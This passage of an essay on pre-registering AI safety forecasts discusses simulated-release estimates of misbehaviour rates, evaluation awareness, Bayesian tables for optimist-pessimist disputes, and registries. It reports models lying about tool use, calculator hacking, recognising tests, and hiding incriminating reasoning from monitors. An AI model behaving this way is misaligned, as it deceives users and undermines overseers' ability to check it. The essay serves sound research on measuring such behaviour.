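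Public accounts of the result left out important qualifications. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues presented the 92 percent as a finding of "our GPT-5.4 study", which their own table contradicts. In its announcement, OpenAI correctly distinguished the pre-registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 from the retrospective ones, but it mentioned neither the April revision nor the outcome of H1 or H2. The Decoder, a technology news site, then reported that the simulation had correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time, without saying that this applied only to large changes. Readers had to consult the appendix to learn what the registered study had found.

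### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody has listed

For H3, Williams and colleagues had to define how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they would expect to miss it. They assumed their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 percent for each.

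The audit needs at least ten cases, but a sample might contain far fewer than average, so the expected number has to be higher than ten. The number of cases in a large sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number is 20, the chance of seeing nine or fewer is about 0.5 percent. The detection limit is therefore 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations, or about one in 35,000.

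The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with H3, but the limit is not especially low. In 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested, and the audit might have missed an equally common new fault. If ChatGPT sent ten million replies a day, a fault with a rate just below the limit would occur nearly 300 times a day.

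The assumption that the audit catches everything with ten or more cases is harder to defend. The only evidence for it is that the audit found calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, when the team later ran it on a simulated release of that model. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the behaviour before the real release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and the team already knew it was there. In a better test, somebody outside the team would plant ten examples each of several invented faults in the sample and see how many of the faults the audit finds.

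### Whether the model could tell that it was being tested

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model to judge whether each conversation came from real use or from a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for metagaming, or reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

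| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated release | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A standard programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-like phrasing or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

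This is the study's most convincing result, because the differences are very large and don't depend on how the forecasts are scored. It was also the easiest case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, the new model has to continue conversations begun by its predecessor, and a capable model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring on this point. The simulation predicted 2.7 statements of evaluation awareness per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 2.2, though both figures include only what the model wrote in its reasoning.

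### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply in each, and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

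The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models had the higher rate of a given fault 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Grading without seeing the model's reasoning, as outsiders would have to, raised the average error for dishonesty from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

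*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a longer analysis of five models, found that 95 percent of forecasts based on WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to tell whether a fault's rate has doubled. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though nobody had seen the behaviour when those conversations took place.

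The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of dishonesty that tend to arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for all eight kinds of dishonesty, so the finding that these six were forecast worse is more reliable than the figure of 37. They attribute the larger errors to old and simple data. Two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

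Lying about tools is one of the six, so an outsider forecasting whether the next chatbot will deceive its users about web searches would be working where public data performs worst. She could still use WildChat to compare two models on the same conversations, as long as she registered that comparison and made no claim about real rates.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging each reply. Eleven of the models were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical. Everyday chats may therefore reveal something about more dangerous tendencies. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may only reflect how good the models are in general, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

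### Rare harms and new abilities

Randomly sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one such failure.

OpenAI says in its announcement that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit is optimistic if the sample contains only 200,000 conversations, roughly the number the team analysed for GPT-5.2. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 200,000 replies rules out only rates above about one in 67,000, at 95% confidence.

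Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the dangerous conversations and then correcting for it. Suppose 1 percent of conversations concern weapons, and every disastrous reply occurs in one of these. A rate of one disastrous reply in ten million conversations overall would then be one in 100,000 among conversations about weapons. If the team simulated a million of those, it would expect to see ten disastrous replies, and multiplying the observed rate by 1 percent would recover the overall rate. This could make rare harms measurable with fewer simulations, but only if the team knows which kinds of conversation produce them. If the disastrous replies occur in conversations about tax returns instead, the team will see none and may conclude that the model is safe.

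As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, oversampling doesn't help with abilities the old model lacked. People didn't ask GPT-5.2 to do things they knew it couldn't do, so its conversations contain few requests that would test a successor's new abilities. Users also change their habits once a better model arrives.

Replaying sessions is harder with agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. To replay a programmer's session, the new model has to edit files and send requests, and doing so on live systems could cause the damage the team is trying to forecast. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. When the second model had no further help, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of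 past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, though a more capable model might still tell the difference.

The graders may also become less reliable if models stop reasoning openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a team should state in its registration how it would distinguish a more honest model from one whose misbehaviour the grader misses.

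### Whether later forecasts were checked

The last step of Williams and colleagues' method is to check the forecasts after release. Chan's proposal, which they cite, also depends on somebody comparing predictions with results. OpenAI has published forecasts with several releases but has compared them with results less consistently.

The first forecast appeared in GPT-5.4's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The actual figure was later measured at 63. If the two measurements are comparable, this estimate was closer than the revised forecast of 37 that the team registered in April. OpenAI also wrote that, given its estimates, "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Lying about tools then tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21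 percent of replies. OpenAI had set no threshold for "very significant", so whether this increase qualifies depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the absolute rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two days after the team first looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes. OpenAI forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies and described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It also warned that removing personal details from conversations might cause the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated. The fabricated-facts category contributed most to H1's failure, so part of that failure may have come from faulty measurement. The team would need to show this on new data, since anyone could rescue a failed hypothesis by finding fault with its least favourable category.

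Nobody has published a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the simulation software had changed so much that the old estimates and the new measurements could no longer be compared. The effect is visible in the harassment forecast, which was 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI expected the two models to break its content rules about equally often. OpenAI said it would make a fair check a priority in future cards. It could have avoided the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the old software and graders and running them once more on GPT-5.5's real conversations, as the method's last step requires.

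The GPT-5.6 forecasts were better in other respects. OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that flaws shared by both would largely cancel out. It also checked the simulation's realism on GPT-5.5's conversations and found a median error of 1.2. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40 percent. Only these two changes passed its significance test, which used a 10 percent threshold and did not correct for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, such a test would produce one false alarm on average.

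The card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, opens with a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The GPT-5.6 card included forecasts of rates for ordinary ChatGPT use in its section on disallowed content. The same section of the Astra card has no such forecasts and doesn't report how the forecasts for Sol turned out.

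## When opposing camps read the same result differently

Suppose the grader marks 60 of the old chatbot's answers as deceptive and 40 of the new one's. The registered prediction was a fall of at least a fifth, so it came true. The optimist says that honesty is carrying over from one model to the next. The pessimist says she expected this result because the new model is still too weak to gain anything by lying. They agree about what happened but disagree about what it implies for much more capable models. Good resolution criteria can settle whether a prediction came true, but to make progress on what the result implies, each side has to say beforehand how likely each possible result would be if its theory were true.

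### How far a result should move each side

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For a choice between the optimists' theory and the pessimists', it says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the optimists are right ÷ probability of the result if the pessimists are right)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the result should change nobody's mind, however carefully the researcher obtained it. The table shows how the result changes the beliefs of an undecided reader who gives each theory a 50 percent chance before the test.

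| Probability of a large fall in deception: optimists' theory | Pessimists' theory | Likelihood ratio if it falls | Reader's belief in the optimists' theory if it falls | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |

A convinced pessimist changes her estimate less. If she gave the optimists' theory a 10 percent chance, a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises that to about 13 percent, and a ratio of 4.5 raises it to 33 percent.

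Suppose a reader thinks a hypothesis is 50% likely to be true, and gives the expected result a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. The expected result would raise the reader's belief by about 6 percentage points, and the unexpected one would lower it by 25. The reader also thinks the expected result is four times as likely as the unexpected one, so the gain and loss balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities. The same is true of any test, so nobody can expect a result to strengthen their view on average without contradicting themselves.

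More tests of the same kind may not help either. Suppose the pessimist puts the probability of a pass at 0.7 because she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the new model is too weak to sustain a deception. A model that weak would pass every such test, so she must give ten passes in a row a probability of at least 0.7. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, even if the model passes a thousand tests.

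### Blaming the model's weakness and blaming the test

The pessimist expects a model to behave well until it is capable enough to act against its developers with a fair chance of success. If she said so before the test, good behavior from current models is little evidence against her view, and it would be unfair to accuse her of changing her prediction to fit the result.

However, the pessimist's claim that the model was too weak to deceive can be tested. Researchers could instruct the model to deceive a reviewer and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds easily, yet stays honest when nobody asks it to lie, it wasn't too weak. If the pessimist then raises the level of capability at which she expects deception, and raises it again after the next model, she is protecting her theory from evidence. She also can't dismiss a model's honest behavior and then treat every clumsy lie by a weak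 model as strong confirmation, unless she had given such lies a higher probability than the optimist did.

When a model misbehaves in a test, the optimist can say that the test was contrived. This is often reasonable, because a scenario built to tempt a model may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use, and GPT-5.2 almost always recognised tests for scheming as tests. But he is also predicting that the misbehaviour will disappear when somebody rewrites the prompts to resemble real requests. If it persists and he objects to the new prompts too, he should say which prompts he would accept.

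An optimist who dismisses a bad result because the test was contrived needs to have applied the same standard to results he liked. A contrived test is also poor evidence of good behaviour, since the model may recognise that it is being tested. A pessimist is equally inconsistent if he discards a clean result because the model knew it was being watched, but keeps an alarming one from the same test.

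A result can count against a theory even when its defenders are right that something else probably caused it. Suppose the optimist thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that the prompts were odd enough to make any model deceive more. If they weren't, a rise in deception had only a 5 percent chance under his theory. His total probability for a rise was therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. If deception does rise, he can truthfully say that the prompts probably caused it, since the chance of that is now 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or 69 percent. But if a rise had a 40 percent chance under the pessimists' theory, an undecided reader should still lower the probability of the optimists' theory from 50 to 27 percent. To reverse that drop, the optimist has to show that the prompts really were odd.

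### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to do this for the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

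The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about this risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks in spring 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

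The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the forecasts changed so little, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. For each one, they stated how high they would put the risk if the answer was yes and if it was no. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code behind the analysis, includes an example of a worthless question, where a forecaster puts the risk at 3 percent and would keep that forecast whatever the answer.

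By this measure, one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 percentage points. One strong crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group said that they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. An agreement about interpretation should look roughly like this one, which both sides reached before they knew the answer.

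Two people can disagree widely about a risk even when the answer to a single question would bring them into agreement. Suppose both put the risk at 25 percent if an AI system escapes human control by 2030 and at 0.1 percent if none does. If one thinks an escape is 80 percent likely and the other thinks it is 1 percent likely, their overall forecasts will be about 20 percent and 0.3 percent, but they would agree completely once they knew the answer in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a question capable of closing most of a large gap probably doesn't exist, because people who had one would already disagree less. That doesn't quite follow, given this example, although the participants turned out not to disagree in this way.

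Most of their disagreement was about later events. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 percent.

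The study had 22 participants, with most of the sceptics drawn from one profession and most of the concerned group from one social network, so it can't show how the wider debate would go. It does record what each participant promised to believe. But the published data identify participants only by alias, so in 2030 readers will be able to compare each group's views with its promises, but not check whether a named person kept theirs.

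### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have gone further in getting opponents to commit before an experiment. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, which its supporters locate mainly in the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for testing the two theories against each other. Leading supporters of both signed it, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory.

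Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, known as the Cogitate Consortium, reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). They recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
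|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best from the back of the cortex | From the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but the prefrontal cortex mostly didn't show which way it faced |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Steady activity at the back | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Steady activity at the back, but generally no burst when the image disappeared |
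| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex with visual areas that recognise categories | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

The supporters and the neutral researchers had registered the predictions, the pass-or-fail rules and the interpretation of the expected outcomes. They had also said how central each prediction was. Reading content from the back of the cortex, for example, was not a critical test of integrated information theory, so its supporters couldn't later claim much credit for passing. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, using a third of the sample to refine the analysis and the rest to test it.

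Both theories failed important tests. Ferrante and colleagues, who include Dehaene, Tononi and other supporters of each theory, wrote that the missing synchrony contradicts a claim of integrated information theory and that the missing bursts challenge the workspace theory. Getting theorists to sign such statements about their own theories is an achievement. The failures were also hard to blame on weak equipment. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that the prefrontal sites that did not respond when an image disappeared had responded strongly when it appeared.

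Supporters of each theory continued to support it, and the consortium declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium borrowed the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that failed predictions can weaken a research programme without refuting it. Supporters of the workspace theory then published their own reading of the data. Tononi and Christof Koch, who both support integrated information theory, have since joined Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, in signing a plan for a new test in monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

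Each of the theories has a mathematical or computational core, which nobody can yet test directly, and a proposal about where in the brain that core operates. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that after a bad result, a theorist could change the location and keep the core. In the AI dispute, a pessimist can likewise raise the capability level at which she expects models to defect and keep the rest of her theory. A pass-or-fail rule also doesn't specify how much a failure should lower confidence in a theory, and Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative framework. The *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), from a related project, begins to supply one. It commits its researchers to comparing registered predictions by a Bayesian method, and states before the experiment that the results will bear most on integrated information theory.

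### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022) published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of a gold medal at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or higher. Christiano separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent.

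He also wrote down what he would conclude from different results. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would raise both by less. A silver or bronze would change neither. He added that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine.

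Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, which they measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky had given gold twice Christiano's probability, so a gold medal would earn him one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first wrote that after a gold medal readers should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as his own. When a reader objected, Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably update much less, since neither man had thought carefully about the question.

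Before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, Christiano explained how he would judge his bet with Yudkowsky on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own grading if it was defensible, but not a result from a system that its makers had adjusted after seeing the problems, or the best of a hundred attempts. He also admitted that Yudkowsky's phrase "by end of 2025" and his own wording might describe slightly different events.

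In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a language model that had scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold, as Mowshowitz (2025) recounts in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, the hardest. Yudkowsky therefore won the main bet, while Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it. In 2022, Christiano had also addressed the case where an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, so readers knew that he should update, but by less than the full amount.

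Mowshowitz remarks that by 2025 many people already put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40 percent. A promise like Christiano's, to move from 25 to 40 percent, means little to someone who has reached 60 percent for other reasons. Christiano could have promised to double his odds instead, which would move him from 25 percent to 40, or from 60 percent to 75.

People who accepted the medal results still disagreed about what they implied. Mowshowitz was alarmed because general-purpose language models had won the medals. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who declined to comment on any result whose makers hadn't disclosed their method before the contest. Tao's reason was that extra time or a choice among several solutions can make a weak contestant score like a strong one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the problems the models solved were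 no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the one they failed to solve was too hard to be informative.

Epoch AI had a better claim than most to that opinion, because its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) had set out how it would interpret the results shortly before the contest. It warned that medals were an unreliable measure and that readers would have to examine the problems. But it also gave only a 5 percent chance to a language model producing a creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6, and said that solving either problem would show at least a leap forward in writing proofs. Both models solved problem 3. Epoch AI's follow-up called the result incremental progress and didn't discuss the failed forecast.

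The explanation was good. Problem 3 is usually hard, but in 2025 the coach of the American team rated it only 25 on a scale where the sixth problem scored 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many easy and medium problems. The mistake was to use a problem's number as a measure of its difficulty. If Epoch AI's forecast had instead specified "a problem that the coach rates 35 or higher", nobody would have needed to explain the result away.

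### A table that both sides sign

The forecasters promised specific changes of opinion, but mostly about events years away. The neuroscientists had neutral judges and agreed interpretations, but no numbers for how much a failed prediction should change anyone's mind. Christiano gave numbers, but he judged his own bet, and Yudkowsky published no matching list of updates. An agreement between AI optimists and pessimists could combine neutral judges and agreed interpretations with specific, numerical commitments to change opinion.

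For example, the chatbot researcher could write 1,000 requests for recent information and give each to a model twice, with its search tool switched off. In the checked version, the researcher tells the model that a reviewer will compare its answer with a record of its searches. In the unchecked version, the researcher tells it that nobody keeps a record. Suppose the old model deceived 60 times in each version. The optimist expects the next model to deceive about equally often in both versions too. The pessimist expects models to deceive more often in the unchecked version once they are capable enough to exploit the missing record.

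Both sides first choose a claim, such as "the honesty of today's models will carry over to much more capable ones." The optimist gives it an 80 percent chance of being true, and the pessimist gives it 20 percent. They then agree on how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers here are invented, and "gap" means the number of extra deceptive answers in the unchecked version.

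| Result for the next model | Probability if the claim is true | If it is false | Agreed interpretation | Optimist moves from 80% to | Pessimist moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under 15, and at most 80 deceptive answers when checked | 0.70 | 0.40 | Null result: honesty carried over by one step | 88% | 30% |
| Gap under 15, but more than 80 deceptive answers when checked | 0.10 | 0.15 | The model is less honest, but not because it thinks nobody is looking | 73% | 14% |
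| Gap of 15 to 34 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Inconclusive, and neither side may cite it | 80% | 20% |
| Gap of 35 or more | 0.05 | 0.30 | The model is more honest when it expects a check | 40% | 4% |

If the two sides can't agree on the probabilities, each can register its own, and readers can work out how much each side should change its view given the result. A second table lists the explanations that either side may give for an unwelcome result.

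| Explanation | Who might use it | Check registered before the release | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognised the test | Either side | A fresh copy of the model labels each prompt as a test or ordinary use | If it calls more than a fifth of them tests, the result is void, whichever side it favours |
| The model is too weak to gain by lying | Pessimist | The researcher tells the model to deceive a reviewer in 200 trials | If it succeeds in fewer than half, a null result counts for less; otherwise it counts for more |
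| The prompts were contrived | Optimist | Three outsiders judge whether real users would send them, and she drops any that two reject | The optimist can't raise this objection after the release |
| The company shipped an unfinished version | Optimist | She repeats the test once, 90 days later | The repeat replaces the first result |

The check on the model's ability to deceive makes the largest difference. If the claim is false, a null result has a probability of 0.65 when the model is too weak to gain by lying and 0.15 when it is strong enough. The 0.40 in the first table is the average of these two equally likely cases. If the model fails to fool the reviewer, a null result therefore raises the pessimist's estimate only from 20 to 21 percent. If the model fools the reviewer easily and the result is still null, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.7, and her estimate rises to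 54 percent. Because a model might hide its ability, a pessimist worried about this should specify in advance what other evidence of ability she would accept.

The agreement also has to name a judge whom neither side employs, who decides which row applies and whether each check succeeded. After the result, somebody may well think of an explanation that isn't on the list, and it may be correct. The judge can record it as a hypothesis for the next test, but both sides must still make the changes they agreed to, because otherwise either side could avoid them by coming up with a new explanation.

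### Theories without near-term predictions

Such a table is useful only if the two theories give different probabilities to something that could happen soon. Christiano and Yudkowsky also searched for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make some very surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.

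Someone can honestly hold a theory that makes no near-term predictions. A pessimist may believe that a dangerous model would behave exactly like a safe one until the day it defects, and a sceptic may think that the decisive events are centuries away. Neither has anything to register, and pre-registration cannot force them to adopt a theory that makes near-term predictions.

If a pessimist gives every result of the next ten tests the same probability as the optimist does, all her likelihood ratios equal 1. Neither a clean record nor an alarming one can then favor either view, so she has to rest her case on theoretical arguments. Many people on both sides would be reluctant to stop citing the latest experiment, and asking them to fill in the probabilities quickly shows whether they are entitled to cite it.

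## Who keeps the record and what makes people stick to it

A registration is useful only if someone keeps a copy that its author can't change, and someone compares that copy with what she later reports. The chatbot researcher can store her plan on a free website. Keeping the record is harder when a plan describes something dangerous, or when a company promises to behave a certain way and then judges for itself whether it did.

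### Where a researcher can lodge a plan

| Place | Who can read the plan | Who reviews it first | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Framework | Everyone, at once or after an embargo of up to four years | Usually nobody | Nobody has to compare the plan with the paper |
| AsPredicted | People the author shows it to, until she makes it public | Nobody | A plan can stay private forever |
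| Journal, as a Registered Report | Editors and reviewers, and later the public | Experts | Review can take longer than a model stays current |
| Regulator | The regulator's staff | The regulator, if it has the expertise | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Dedicated database | Depends on its rules | Researchers in the field | Somebody has to pay for it and run it |

On a contested question, a researcher could register five incompatible predictions privately on AsPredicted and publish only the one that came true. On the Open Science Framework, the other four would become public when their embargoes ended. AsPredicted is still a reasonable choice for someone who makes her plan public immediately.

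If a journal takes six months to review a plan, several new models may come out in the meantime. The researcher can allow for this by asking the journal to approve a plan for the first eligible model released after acceptance.

### Scher's registry for safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, AI safety researcher Aaron Scher considered a registry linked to a journal that welcomed null results. Researchers would submit their plans to the registry, and the journal would guarantee publication whatever they found. Researchers could then see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results, more than any person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems behave.

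He listed many drawbacks. Readers can learn almost nothing about a technique from a failed experiment if the people who ran it were incompetent, so the registry would need reviewers, and the best reviewers might have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some work private. Researchers may not want to spend weeks writing up a failure for a journal that their colleagues don't respect.

Including dangerous research in the registry would also lead more people to it, but if it were left out, a novice might notice the gap and fill it. Scher doubts this argument because it would count against any clear map of the field. He worries more that registering could commit researchers to publishing a dangerous result, or that their silence after registering would reveal that they had found something.

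Scher concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea" because of its costs and the chance it would fail. He preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers. He seems too pessimistic about the registry half of his proposal. The Open Science Framework already stores plans for free, so safety researchers could start with a shared label and a public list there. The guaranteed journal is the expensive half because it needs editors and reviewers.

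Nothing quite like Scher's registry appears to exist yet. The NeurIPS (2021) pre-registration workshop had a similar aim, but it was a one-day event for the whole field and kept no permanent record of safety experiments.

### Sealing a plan

Suppose a company wants to forecast how many of 100 hacking tasks its next model will complete. Publishing the tasks could help criminals, but nobody would believe a forecast that the company revealed only after the results. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

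The company posts the file's hash on a public site that records the date. After the test, it releases the file, and anyone can calculate the hash and check that it matches the posted one.

The company also has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording "the model will complete [number] tasks" could hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched.

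A matching hash proves that the file existed when the company posted the hash, but it doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the test. Keeping the plan secret also prevents outsiders from suggesting improvements. A company that wants both secrecy and review could show the plan to one trusted reviewer before posting the hash.

Sealing also makes it easy to hide failures. A forecaster with no skill could seal 40 yes-or-no forecasts, get 20 right by luck, and open only those. Readers would see 20 correct forecasts out of 20, a record that someone guessing 20 times has about a one-in-a-million chance of achieving. She could also seal five forecasts that together cover every possible score, so that one is certain to come true.

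To keep forecasters from opening only their successful forecasts, a registry can number every sealed forecast and publish the count under the forecaster's name. Readers would then know if a forecaster had opened only 20 out of 40. The registry can also set a date by which every forecast must be opened and give any that stays sealed the worst possible score.

Suppose she had put 80 percent on each answer. Each of her 20 hits has a Brier score of 0.04 and each of her 20 misses 0.64, so her average is 0.34 if she opens everything. If she hides the misses, the registry scores each of them as 1 and her average rises to 0.52. She therefore gets her best score by opening everything, which lets readers see that she did worse than someone who said 50 percent every time.

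A forecaster could keep some sealed forecasts out of their count by filing them under a colleague's name or on another website. The registry should therefore count forecasts by organisation, and readers should ignore any sealed forecast the registry doesn't hold.

Compulsory opening is a problem if the plan is still dangerous on the opening date. To deal with this, the company can hash the forecast, the scoring rule and the tasks as three separate files, each with its own random string. On the opening date, it publishes the forecast and scoring rule and gives the tasks to a government institute, which confirms that they match their hash. The public can then score the forecast without learning hacking techniques from the tasks.

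### Keeping a plan out of the next model's training data

A public plan can spoil the experiment it describes. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model's training data may include the researcher's 1,000 prompts and her explanation that they test for false claims about searching. The model might then answer those prompts honestly because it recognises them, but still make false claims to ordinary users.

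The risk that a chatbot has seen the plan depends on timing. If the next chatbot's main training ends months before its release, as GPT-4's did, a plan that the researcher publishes ten days before the release will come too late for most of its training data. The plan could easily be in the training data of the chatbot after that, which matters if she means to test several successors. A chatbot with a working search tool could also find the plan during the test, so she should check its search records for her registration page.

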